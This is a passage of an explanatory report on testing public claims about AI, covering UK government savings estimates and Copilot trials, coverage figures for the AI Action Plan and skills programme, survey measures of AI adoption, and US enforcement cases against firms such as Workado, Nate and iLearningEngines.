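In *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated the £45 billion as unsupported hype. It named hype as one of four barriers to digital government, along with old systems, dependence on a few suppliers and reliance on overseas providers. The MPs recommended a published framework for judging digital spending, with annual progress reports from each department. The government had until 20 July to respond. In her answer eight days before the report, Baroness Lloyd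 had conceded that the £45 billion was not a forecast, but she didn't supply the evidence the MPs wanted.

### Two trials of Copilot

The largest trial ministers can point to tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The UK government announced the results in June 2025 in *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, and tied them to its effort to "achieve £45 billion in savings". The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same tool among its own staff and reached a much less impressive conclusion, quoted in the web note *ai net zero productivity in real office settings*.

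| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 20,000 civil servants, for three months | Staff of one department |
| Measure | Participants' own estimates of time saved | Participants' estimates, plus observers who watched people do tasks |
| Comparison group | None reported | Colleagues without Copilot |
| Result | 26 minutes saved a day | Small savings on most tasks, extra time on some, no evidence of higher productivity |

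The 26-minute figure accurately reflects what participants said. The government disclosed that the savings were self-reported, but only in the notes to editors at the end of the release. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and those who like a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told MPs that self-reports were "notoriously unreliable" and that the Department for Business and Trade had found differences between the savings people reported and those observers saw.

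The release also seems to contain an arithmetical error that understates the time saved. Over 220 working days, 26 minutes a day comes to about 13 working days, or more than two and a half working weeks. "Nearly 2 weeks" is right only if 13 working days are compared with a 14-day fortnight. The claim that the time saved equals 1,130 people's work for a year fits the longer period.

In the Department for Business and Trade, Copilot saved the most time on written tasks. Scheduling and generating images took longer with it, sometimes because the output was poor and sometimes because staff would not otherwise have done the task. Marcus said data analysis in Excel and work in PowerPoint had got worse. Staff without Copilot noticed no improvement in the productivity of colleagues who had it.

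This trial's sample must have been far smaller, since the whole department has far fewer than 20,000 staff, and asking colleagues whether they noticed a change doesn't measure output. A team could produce 3% more without colleagues noticing, so finding no evidence of a gain doesn't prove there was none. But this trial had a comparison group and observers, so it is the better guide to whether saved minutes turned into more work.

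The government also has better evidence than its own headline trial, because it comes from a direct comparison. The UK Government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), its guidance on making the case for digital projects, cites a study in which people using ChatGPT took 17 minutes to write a business document, against 27 minutes for people without it, and the quality was higher. This fits the finding that Copilot helped most with writing. However, the study measured one defined task, and civil servants do many others.

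### From a saved minute to a saved pound

Several things have to happen before time saved by an AI tool becomes money:

1. The time saved has to exceed the time spent checking and correcting the output.
2. The minutes have to be usable. Someone can finish a short case in a free 26 minutes, but probably not in 13 gaps of two minutes each.
3. Staff have to spend the time on something useful.
4. The office then has to produce more or better work, or its managers have to cut a budget, for instance by leaving a post vacant.
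5. The gain has to be larger than the cost of licences, training and mistakes.

The first step failed for some tasks in the Department for Business and Trade, and the third or fourth may have failed for the rest. One serious mistake in a social work file could also outweigh many hours saved on typing. Marcus described a transcription tool at a local council that had invented an episode of suicidal intent in a client's record.

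Savings also depend on how managers use the time AI frees up. In *Measuring up*, Marcus's colleague Parker (2026) wrote that social workers hoped to spend the time they saved on their clients, while some managers implied that they would increase caseloads instead. Larger caseloads would look like a productivity gain at first, but if more social workers then resigned, the council's recruitment costs would offset some of it.

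Employing fewer contractors may be the quickest way to save cash. According to the review, a digital contractor costs an average of £182,000 a year, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. If a team saves enough time to do without one contractor, an auditor can find the saving in the accounts.

### An office of 1,000 people

Suppose an office has 1,000 staff who each cost £50,000 a year and work 220 days of 7.5 hours. An hour of their time costs about £30. If each person saves 26 minutes a day, they save 95 hours a year, worth about £2,900, or £2.9 million for the whole office. Licences at £300 per person would cost £300,000 a year.

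| Minutes saved a day | Share put to use | Value of the time used | Value minus licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 100% | £2.89 million | £2.59 million |
| 26 | 25% | £0.72 million | £0.42 million |
| 13 | 25% | £0.36 million | £0.06 million |
| 13 | 10% | £0.14 million | −£0.16 million |

A press release would normally use the top row. In all four cases, though, the office spends £300,000 more, because it has bought licences and still employs 1,000 people. Managers would have to leave six posts vacant to recover the cost of the licences in cash, and cut 58 to turn the whole £2.9 million into cash.

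An official could reasonably defend buying the tool even if the 26-minute figure is badly exaggerated. At these prices, the licences pay for themselves if each person does an extra 2.7 minutes of useful work a day. Training and support would raise that threshold, but probably not to 26 minutes.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objections

*Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports the main findings of a briefing on these estimates that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in May 2026. The briefing found that most studies measure only time or cost, not whether services improved. Many leave out the lifetime cost of the technology, and positive results get more attention than mixed ones. Companies that sell AI also influence the research and how the results are presented. For instance, the chief executive of Microsoft UK repeated the 26-minute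 figure in the government's press release.

Parker added that some surveys ask people how much time they saved but don't let them answer that a task took longer. The average can't fall below zero, so even a useless tool will appear to save time if a few people are enthusiastic or mistaken. The institute recommends publishing ranges instead of single numbers and checking self-reports against observed work.

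The briefing also criticised a newer method, in which researchers ask a language model which tasks a language model could do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* described this as circular. The government's 2026 guidance uses this method. Analysts at the Government Digital Service, the central team for digital services, had a language model read 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score more than 1.5 million tasks for how far current AI could automate or assist them. They have published the method so that departments can run it themselves. The objection is weaker if somebody checks a sample of the scores against real work, but without that check the scores show only what a model predicts. Models have also improved quickly enough that old scores may be too low.

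### A smaller number

The guidance estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion from lower costs and £5.2 billion from productivity gains. So only about 17% of the total is cash. Nobody knows whether the same share applies to the £36 billion for the whole public sector, but if it did, the cash part would be about £6 billion.

The guidance equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which can't be right as printed because it would value a civil servant's time at £1,000 an hour. The hours may be a weekly figure, which would give about £19 an hour, a plausible civil service wage.

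The Copilot trial isn't evidence that the £45 billion is on its way. The guidance gives the £1.1 billion as 5.3% of salary spending, so civil service salaries come to about £21 billion. The trial's 26 minutes is 5.8% of a 7.5-hour day. If every civil servant really saved that much time and used all of it well, the gain would be worth about £1.2 billion a year, less than 3% of £45 billion. The trial covered one general-purpose assistant, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from automating whole services.

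The guidance's best examples cover whole services. It reports that Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity network that gives free advice, used an AI system to cut the annual cost of handling enquiries from £500,000 to under £30,000, and that waiting times fell from 24 hours to under a minute. This is much easier to check than minutes saved per person, because the charity can show its spending before and after. But the advisers moved from the contact centre to frontline work, so the charity may still be paying them. An auditor would need to see the whole payroll before calling the difference a cash saving, and would need a count of clients helped before and after to value the extra advice.

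## What do coverage figures count?

Coverage figures count things such as the recommendations a government has acted on, the workers it has trained or the hospitals it has equipped. A government can publish these figures even when it can't yet show savings. They are often easier to check than savings because somebody keeps a list of what was counted, but the publisher usually decides what goes on the list.

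Every coverage figure depends on what is counted (such as people, courses or scans), the total it is a share of, and the threshold something must pass to count. A publisher can choose a flattering version of each without stating anything false.

### One programme, three percentages

Suppose a council has 2,000 staff in 20 departments and buys an AI writing assistant. It hands out 900 licences across 18 of the departments, and 240 people use the tool at least once a week.

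| Possible headline | Counted | Out of | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI reaches 90% of departments" | 18 departments | 20 departments | at least one licence |
| "45% of staff equipped with AI" | 900 staff | 2,000 staff | holding a licence |
| "12% of staff use AI every week" | 240 staff | 2,000 staff | weekly use |

The council could also divide 240 by 900 and announce that 27% of licence holders use the tool weekly. That figure would help the council decide how many licences to renew, but it isn't a share of the workforce. A checker should therefore ask for the raw counts, from which anyone can calculate all four percentages. None of them measures whether the council's work has improved.

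### 38 of 50 actions

On 29 January 2026 the UK government published a progress report on Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations. Liz Kendall wrote in the foreword that ministers had "met 38 of the 50 actions – three-quarters of the Plan". The government used narrower wording in the introduction, saying it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions".

The commitments are the UK Government's January 2025 replies to Clifford's recommendations, and some promised much less than he had recommended. In 13 of the 50 replies, the government wrote "Agree" and then promised little more than to explore, scope or consider the idea. For example, Clifford recommended a centrally funded service to spread successful pilots, and the technology department agreed to "scope the development" of one, which it could do without building the service.

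The government also judges its own progress. It publishes the status of each action on a dashboard built by Number 10's data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), the trade body techUK picked out compute planning, AI Growth Zones, skills programmes and new institutions as the areas with the most progress. The table compares one action from each.

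| Action | Clifford's recommendation | Government's commitment | Evidence in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long-term computing plan, backed by a ten-year investment commitment | A strategy and a ten-year roadmap | A published roadmap, and £2 billion for expansion by 2030 |
| 4 | Growth zones that speed up the building of data centres | A first zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, and a process for choosing others | Five designated zones |
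| 18 | Undergraduate and master's scholarships on the scale of the Rhodes, starting with 100 scholars | Explore the right level of study, and aim to open a scheme by autumn 2026 | The Spärck scholarships, for "hundreds" of master's students |
| 50 | A unit to maximise Britain's stake in the most advanced AI | A new function to partner with AI companies | The Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million |

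The scholarships are the strongest of the four. The scheme is larger than Clifford's first cohort, and a separate programme offers up to 350 undergraduate scholarships in 2026. The Sovereign AI Unit also exists and has put £8 million, or 1.6% of its maximum budget, into a drug discovery dataset. Its next phase was not due to start until April, after the count.

The evidence for the other two is weaker. The government's reply had already turned the ten-year investment commitment into a ten-year roadmap, and the £2 billion covers only the years to 2030. The five growth zones meet the commitment to designate them, but they were meant to speed up building. The progress report lists "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do, yet it describes their pledged investment and forecast jobs in the present tense.

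The dashboard was stricter on copyright. Clifford had asked for rules on text and data mining (the copying of works to train AI) at least as competitive as the European Union's. The law firms Lewis Silkin (2026) and CMS, in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), reported that the dashboard showed no work on this reform. The government's reply had mentioned only the consultation already under way, so a lenient official could have marked the action as met.

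Lewis Silkin gave the whole record "a solid C" and found that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. One of these asked the government to require every regulator to publish an annual account, with figures, of how it had enabled AI innovation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says Kendall wrote to 19 regulators about their plans on 28 January 2026, the day before the progress report came out. If the dashboard counts that recommendation as met, it relies on those letters.

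A simple count also gives every action the same weight, so naming a few "quick wins" counts for as much as expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. The figures for that expansion are easy to misread too. In its infographic, the UK Government reported a tenfold increase, from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, beside a 2030 target of 420 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The target is twenty times the 21 exaflops Britain already had, so it had reached 5% of the target, though a reader who knows about the twentyfold promise could easily take the tenfold increase to mean it was halfway there.

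TechUK welcomed the report but said that many of the actions closest to real-world impact were still in progress, such as spreading pilots nationally and helping small firms adopt AI. The trade body had just joined the government's skills programme, so its reservations carry more weight than its praise. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026), published two weeks before the count, had a more critical headline but reported that Britain's top AI firms had raised over £20 billion in private capital.

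Li (2026), a professor at Bayes Business School, objected in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that dashboards record inputs, such as programmes launched and reports published, but don't show whether Britain's growth has changed. Li is right about what the dashboards record. But one year is too short to detect an effect on national growth, so a progress report could not have passed Li's test. A fairer test would measure results one step beyond the launch, such as megawatts connected in the growth zones or scholars enrolled.

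The claim to have met 38 commitments is probably accurate. Kendall's "three-quarters of the Plan" is accurate but misleading, because many readers will take it to mean that three-quarters of what Clifford asked for has happened.

### A million courses

In June 2025 Starmer announced a programme to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. In January 2026 ministers raised the target to 10 million workers and reported that the programme, AI Skills Boost, had delivered over a million courses.

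The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) gives the exact figure as 1,001,147 course completions, reported by 11 partners including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Barclays and BT. The total covers every AI course the partners had delivered since June 2025, from introductory lessons to advanced engineering, and includes courses taken by their own employees. The government declined to break the figure down by partner or course, citing commercial sensitivity.

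The target counts workers, but the progress figure counts courses. If the average learner finished 2.5 courses, the million completions came from about 400,000 people, or 4% of the target instead of 10%. Companies often divide training into short modules, so the average learner probably finished more than one course. It is also doubtful how much of this training the government programme added, because a bank or software company would have trained many of its own staff and customers anyway.

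In May 2026 an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology how it tracked the number of people who had taken courses through the AI Skills Hub, the programme's website. The department replied on 5 June without describing a method. It gave the number of registered learners and added that the Hub "hosts" the programme that had delivered over a million courses.

| Measure | What the government had released by 5 June 2026 |
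|---|---|
| People registered on the Hub | 65,965, on 24 April 2026 |
| Course completions, all partners | 1,001,147, from June 2025 to January 2026 |
| Different people who completed a course | no figure |
| People who passed a test of AI skills | no figure |

Very few of the million courses can have been taken through the Hub, though a reader of that answer might think they all were. PwC UK, the consultancy that designed the site with the public agency Innovate UK, reported that just over 2,000 users had registered and started learning in its first seven months. Even if each had finished ten courses, they would account for about 2% of the million. The rise to nearly 66,000 by April is real growth, but that figure counts everyone who registered, whether or not they started a course.

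The threshold for a completion is also unclear. *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Hub's courses range from 20-minute modules to full master's degrees. A simple count gives them equal weight. The article describes an earlier government website, the Skills Toolkit, which sent people to free online courses during the pandemic. The Toolkit's published figures counted web hits as registrations and some three-minute visits as completions. After FE Week, a newspaper for the further education sector, reported this and the statistics regulator raised concerns, the Department for Education conceded that a completion "may simply represent that a user has accessed learning material". It later paused publication of the data.

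Nobody has shown that the AI Skills Boost partners count completions so loosely. But the total can't be checked without their definitions.

Ministers announced the expanded programme as "free AI training for all". Patel found that about 60% of the more than 590 courses on the Hub charged a fee, although only four of the 137 from Microsoft, Google and Amazon did. Beginners can therefore train for free if they pick the right course, but the ministers' description does not fit the catalogue as a whole.

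Completing a course doesn't show that a learner has gained the skills it teaches. Skills England, a government agency, assessed a selection of the courses against a benchmark of basic AI skills, and learners who finish them get a virtual badge, but the assessment didn't test what each learner can do afterwards. A better test would give a random sample of learners the same practical tasks before the course and three months after it, and compare their results with those of people on the waiting list.

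The Department for Education now does some of this better for Skills Bootcamps, short courses for adults in subjects such as lorry driving. Its *Skills Bootcamps Starts* states that "a start is an instance of training, not the number of individuals trained." Its *Skills bootcamps starts, completions and outcomes* reports the three stages separately. The drawback is delay, since the final figures for the year to March 2024 were not due until the winter of 2025–26.

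Whether the programme counts courses or people also affects its forecast benefit. The government multiplied 10 million workers by average output of about £77,000 each and assumed that training would add 1%, which comes to a little over £7.5 billion a year. If the 10 million were course completions by 4 million people, the same calculation would give about £3 billion. The government called its figure "highly uncertain". The estimate also assumes a 1% gain for someone whose only training was a 20-minute module.

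### A third of chest X-rays

The main health claim in the progress report covers 2.4 million chest X-rays, a third of the NHS total. Ministers described these X-rays as "AI-assisted", while the infographic published the same day called them "AI enabled" and cited only "DHSC Analysis, 2026", the health department's own work.

An X-ray might count as "enabled" if the hospital has the software switched on, while "assisted" suggests that a doctor saw and used the result. If 2.4 million is a third of the total, the NHS took about 7.2 million chest X-rays in the period covered, but the government did not state the period. The health department runs the NHS only in England, so "NHS" may not include hospitals in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

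A checker needs to ask separately whether hospitals have the tool, whether doctors use it, and whether patients benefit. There is some evidence on the first question. In the original plan, published by the UK Government, Clifford wrote that a £21 million fund was paying for AI diagnostic tools at 66 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and that this covered over half of England's acute trusts. The figure of a third of X-rays is closer to measuring use, so it is a better statistic than the number of trusts. A trust could install the software and send few images through it.

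The progress report has no evidence on the third question. Ministers wrote that the tools were "speeding up diagnoses and improving care", but gave no waiting times or results for patients. The software might flag a suspicious X-ray within a minute, but the patient could still wait three weeks for a CT scan if the scanner is fully booked. The X-ray would be AI-assisted, but the diagnosis would come no sooner. Faster reading would help most where a shortage of radiologists is the main cause of delay.

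To measure the benefit, the health department could compare the time from X-ray to diagnosis before and after hospitals adopted the tool, and compare those changes with any in hospitals still waiting for it. It would also need to count the cancers that both the software and the doctor missed, and the false alarms, which can send healthy people for another scan.

Kendall makes a stronger claim about stroke in the foreword, writing that the NHS was "already using AI to halve treatment time". The report doesn't give the number of hospitals, the original treatment time or a source, so the claim can't be checked as worded. "Treatment time" probably means the wait before treatment begins, which is crucial because brain tissue dies while a clot blocks the blood supply. If that wait fell from 140 minutes to 70 at a few pilot hospitals, the claim would be accurate for their patients but misleading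 about the NHS as a whole.

Even small programmes can sound widespread. Minute, a government tool that writes up meetings, supports 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. That is an average of about 45 officials per authority, and local authorities often employ thousands of people.

### How many firms use AI?

Survey estimates of AI use differ by far more than sampling error can explain. The Next Web, citing the ONS, reported that 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. The ONS gives firms a list of AI technologies and asks which, if any, they use.

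Consultancies often report much higher shares. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, while the US Census Bureau found a rate of just under 10% that summer. 3BL Media's *Choosing the Right AI Courses To Build a Skills Wallet*, a company-written article, cites a Gallup poll in which more than half of American employees used AI at work.

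| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, 2026 | British firms with ten or more employees | whether the firm uses any of several AI technologies | 35% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | about 2,000 people in 105 countries | whether their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 88% |
| US Census Bureau, 2025 | a sample drawn from 1.2 million American firms of all sizes | whether the firm had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services | just under 10% |
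| Gallup | American employees | whether they use AI at work | more than half |

The Census Bureau's wording excluded a firm that used a chatbot only for job adverts, because that isn't producing goods or services. McKinsey's wording would include the firm if it did so regularly. McKinsey's sample also leaned towards large companies, and people interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a consultancy's questions about it.

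Firm size strongly affects adoption figures whenever one user is enough to count a firm as an adopter. Suppose every employee has a 5% chance of using AI at work, independently of colleagues. The chance that a firm with n employees has at least one user is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for a firm of five and 92% for a firm of 50.

The ONS figure of 35% leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up about nine in ten British businesses. If 20% of those smaller firms used AI, the share for all firms would be 21.5%. Ministers and critics could each quote the figure that suited them, but neither figure would show how much of a firm's work involves AI. TechUK noted that the government's research found uptake "cautious, uneven, and concentrated in narrow, off-the-shelf uses".

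The definition of adoption also affects economic forecasts. The government's explainer for AI Skills Boost takes its 2024 adoption rate of 5% from an OECD paper and projects 19.2% by 2030 in its middle scenario. The ONS found 12% in 2023 and 35% in 2026, so the OECD paper probably used a stricter threshold.

The government calculates the gain in 2030 by dividing that year's adoption by the 47% it expects in 2034, then multiplying by a 10.1% rise in productivity and an economy of £2,840 billion. At 19.2% adoption, the gain is £117 billion. Using the ONS's 35% instead would raise it to about £214 billion, even though firms would be doing nothing differently.

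The explainer's full range for 2030 is £55 billion to £140 billion. On the day the government published the explainer, the chair of Skills England put AI's potential at £400 billion by 2030 in a blog post, *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026). The £400 billion figure also appears in Clifford's plan. The two estimates could be compatible if £400 billion is a running total over several years, but the blog post doesn't explain the calculation.

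## What happens when a regulator tests a company's figure?

A company can usually refuse an outsider who asks for the records behind a number, but it is much harder to refuse an agency that can demand emails, bank statements and test data. Enforcement cases are therefore the closest thing to a full audit of an AI claim. The clearest cases are American, and in each the investigators' figure was far below the company's. Some of those findings are still allegations that no court has tested.

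### A detector tested on the wrong text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In its August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, traced the number to its source. Workado's product used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and trained on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic writing.

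Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The students had also published results for non-academic writing, which were much worse. On a mixture of human and AI text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. All of this was online, so an outsider who knew which model the product used could have made the same case.

The FTC also described the figure loosely. Its press release gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and the law firm Benesch repeated it as the true accuracy rate. But 53% is only the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and accuracy also counts the human text it correctly left alone. If the students' sample was half human and half AI, and both results came from the same test, the model recognised about 96% of human writing, because 53.2% and 95.8% average to the overall accuracy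 of 74.5%. An FTC official said the product did no better than a coin toss, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*. That is fair for catching AI text, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writers, while on these figures the detector would flag about one in 25.

Workado paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Under the final order, the FTC barred it from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence, and required it to keep that evidence and email its customers about the settlement.

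### A demonstration with people behind it

Nate was a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In February 2020 an investor asked its founder, Albert Saniger, how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% for the company's target customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of American shares, alleged in a civil complaint that workers, mostly in the Philippines, were placing virtually all the orders by hand (SEC, 2025). In June 2021 an employee told Saniger in an internal message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

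Criminal prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York made similar allegations in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. They also alleged that Nate had an internal dashboard showing the automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret.

An employee of one investment fund tested the app by buying something, and the purchase went through, so the test exposed nothing. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to rush investors' orders through, and gave them a list of investors' email addresses. A better test would place many orders from accounts the company can't recognise and time them against the 10-second average that Saniger had claimed to another investor. Even then, a tester might mistake the simple scripted bots Nate introduced in autumn 2021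 for the AI it had described, and would need the internal logs to tell them apart.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the case as the first about AI disclosures to head towards a trial instead of a settlement, with a status conference due on 5 November 2026.

Quinn Emanuel also described an earlier case, against the advertising technology company Kubient. Kubient told investors that its AI software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case over the company's accounts and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

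### Revenue that had left the company first

The largest recent case concerns the sales of iLearningEngines, a Maryland company that sold what it called an AI training platform. It reported $421 million of revenue for 2023, more than 1,000 business customers and about 4.4 million licensed users. On 17 April 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of its former chief executive and former finance chief, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). The indictment alleges that at least 90% of the revenue was fabricated, which would leave at most about $42 million of real sales. Debevoise noted that the alleged fraud was a conventional accounting one, although prosecutors presented the case as being about AI.

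The alleged method was round-tripping. Suppose a company sends $5 million of its lenders' money to a firm that a friend controls, and the friend's firm uses it to buy software licences from the company. The company now has a contract, a customer and a bank statement showing $5 million received, but it has only received back the money it sent out. An investigator can detect this by tracing the payments in both directions, which requires both firms' bank records.

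Investors without those records sued after a research firm that was betting against the company's shares accused it in August 2024 of inventing revenue. On 20 March 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed the suit, finding that the investors had assumed the round trips "without adequate explanation", according to Cole Schotz's *AI Biz Brass, Accounting Firm Shake ‘Fake Revenue’ Suit*. The judge also refused to let them see documents early, according to Paul Hastings (2026), a firm that defended some of the directors. American law normally keeps a company's files closed to shareholders until their complaint survives a first challenge, so they need good evidence before they can see the files. Four weeks after the dismissal, prosecutors unsealed their charges against two of the defendants.

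The judge did not find that the revenue was real, and prosecutors still have to prove the charges. The two cases also differ, because the investors focused on one business partner while prosecutors described many sham customers. But the prosecutors' case weakens the advice to trust company accounts over announcements. Accounts are harder to falsify because an auditor checks them, but prosecutors allege that these executives lied to the auditor too.

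### The two legal tests

American advertising law requires a company to have reliable evidence for a factual claim before making it, a rule lawyers call substantiation. The FTC accused Workado of making a claim that was false, misleading "or was not substantiated at the time". An outside checker who finds no available evidence for a figure can only call it uncheckable, but a regulator can win by showing that the advertiser had no evidence, without proving the number wrong. A company that advertised 98% on a guess would have broken the rule even if a later test happened to give 98%. The evidence also has to match the use, which is why tests on research abstracts could not support a claim about marketing copy.

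The rule for investors covers material misstatements. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would think it important in deciding whether to buy, as Nate's near-zero automation rate plainly would be. The rule applies to untrue statements and to half-truths, which leave out a fact needed to stop the rest from misleading. A half-truth is close to the verdict "accurate but misleading". The SEC must usually show that the person knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, although negligence is enough for some charges. Private investors must also show that the falsehood caused their losses. In April 2026 a New Jersey judge dismissed a suit over another company's AI claims because the investor had not adequately set out falsity, intent or loss (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026).

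### Why most pledges escape

A forecast that turns out wrong doesn't normally break either rule. "We plan to invest £12 billion" is false only if the company had no such plan when it spoke, and proving that means proving what executives believed. Investors who sued the space company Rocket Lab over delays to a new rocket lost in April 2026 because the judge thought it more likely that the executives had sincerely hoped to meet their dates (Bloomberg Law, *Rocket Lab Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Delayed Neutron Launch*, 2026). American law also protects listed companies from many private suits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

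The audience for a figure also matters. A developer that promises a county council 4,000 jobs isn't selling a product to consumers or shares to investors. Britain's advertising code also requires advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim, but it doesn't cover press releases.

Regulators can test some claims about the future, especially promises of income. A seller that tells customers they are likely to make thousands of dollars a month implies that it knows what earlier customers made. The FTC pursued Click Profit, which promised that kind of income from an "AI-powered" online shop. Benesch reported that a fifth of its customers earned nothing after hosting fees and another third earned under $2,500. In 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI over what it called deceptive claims about earnings and refunds. The settlement's headline figure is an $18 million judgment, but the operators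 will pay only $50,000, or 0.3% of it, because they cannot afford the rest, CFO Dive reported.

Pledges often also contain statements about the present. A statement such as "The board has approved the budget" or "we have signed a contract to build" is either true or false when it is made. If a listed company makes a false statement of this kind to investors, the hopeful language around it offers the company little protection.

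### When a minister repeats the number

Ministers don't sell products or shares, so these rules don't cover their savings estimates or investment totals. In Britain, the closest equivalents to these regulators are the Office for Statistics Regulation and the National Audit Office, which have much weaker sanctions. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which suspended the accreditation of the digital employment estimates in 2025, is part of the UK Statistics Authority, as is the ONS, whose figures it regulates. The UK Statistics Authority (2025) told a parliamentary committee that an independent review in 2024 had found the two sufficiently separate in practice. The National Audit Office examines government spending on behalf of Parliament.

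| Body | Figures it covers | What it can inspect | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC (US) | Companies' claims to customers | Company records | Orders, sometimes payments |
| SEC (US) | Claims to investors | Company records and testimony | Lawsuits seeking fines and bans on running companies |
| Office for Statistics Regulation (UK) | Official statistics, and government's public use of figures | Mainly what departments explain or publish | Public letters, loss of accreditation |
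| National Audit Office (UK) | Public spending and its results | Departments' files, and some held by contractors and grant recipients | Reports to Parliament |

Vantage's figure of 11,500 jobs appeared in a government press release, but it is not an official statistic because no government statistician produced it. The regulator does not audit the company's arithmetic, but in its guidance it asks departments to publish the source and method of the numbers they use in public, a principle it calls intelligent transparency. The bare citation behind the £68 billion of pledges falls well short of that, and anyone can write to the regulator to complain. A complaint would probably lead to a published explanation, but nobody from the regulator would visit the sites or read the contracts.

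An explanation can still be useful, as it was for the Skills Toolkit's "completions". A complaint about the million courses in AI Skills Boost could ask how its partners define "completions". AI claims are not an obvious priority for the Office for Statistics Regulation, though. Its *Our current position on regulating, responding to and using AI* concerns the use of AI in producing official statistics and in the regulator's own work. The regulator's letters are public, so a checker can search for an earlier ruling before writing. An archived copy of its *Correspondence* page from early 2026 lists 1,194 letters.

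The National Audit Office has better access. Its auditors could ask for the calculations behind the £45 billion savings estimate, which MPs have already criticised as hype, and compare a department's payroll before and after it bought an AI assistant. However, they audit public spending, so they would mainly look at a private company's pledge if it came with a grant or guarantee. They cannot question a policy's merits or order a minister to correct a speech, and they often report after the money has been spent.

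### Why the cases give no error rate

Investigators usually open a case because something already looks wrong. Doubts about Nate became public through a news article in June 2022. Doubts about iLearningEngines became public through a report by short sellers, who would profit if its shares fell. Regulators seldom announce inquiries they close after finding nothing wrong.

Suppose 1,000 companies publish an AI performance figure, regulators investigate the 20 that look most suspicious, and 18 of those figures are false. The share of all 1,000 figures that are false could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%, because the other 980 could all be true or all be false. The 90% rate applies only to the figures that were investigated. The gaps between claimed and real figures in these cases are also unrepresentative, because a claim of 98% is far more likely to attract a lawsuit if the real figure is 53%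 than if it is 95%.

A regulator could estimate how often advertised figures lack evidence by checking a random sample. The FTC can order companies to supply information for a study without suspecting them of anything. It could ask for the evidence behind 100 randomly chosen accuracy figures from advertisements. If 20 had none, the share of all such figures without evidence would probably be between about 12% and 28%.

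## Can a success rate be calculated?

A success rate is the share of a defined set of claims that proved accurate once they could be tested. Nobody can calculate one for AI announcements yet, because no researcher has followed a complete set of them from press release to result. Auditors have done this for other kinds of promises, mostly about subsidised jobs. The success rates they found vary widely, even within one scheme, and much of the variation comes from the counting rules.

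### Why averaging the audits fails

The AI audits count different things, so their average, 45%, doesn't measure anything. Sightline's 26% was a share of data centres due in 2025, Joshi's 36% was a share of statements that cited no evidence, and the 73% that Bloomberg accepted was a share of dollars on the White House list.

Auditors also choose what to audit. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2025) counted how often the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact examined each member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and most received none. Senator Bernie Sanders received more checks than all the members from 22 states combined. Party made no measurable difference, but being a leader added about two checks a year. The selection doesn't look partisan, but it is a poor sample of what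 politicians say.

Fact-checkers probably treat AI claims the same way. At least six organisations checked Trump's investment totals, while a council that promises 40 jobs from a server hall may never hear from a fact-checker. When Jacobson and Czopek rated Trump's $10 trillion figure false, they compared it with Joe Biden's 2024 claim that a law to support chip factories had attracted $640 billion of private investment. Economists told PolitiFact that Biden's figure also came from announcements, not spending.

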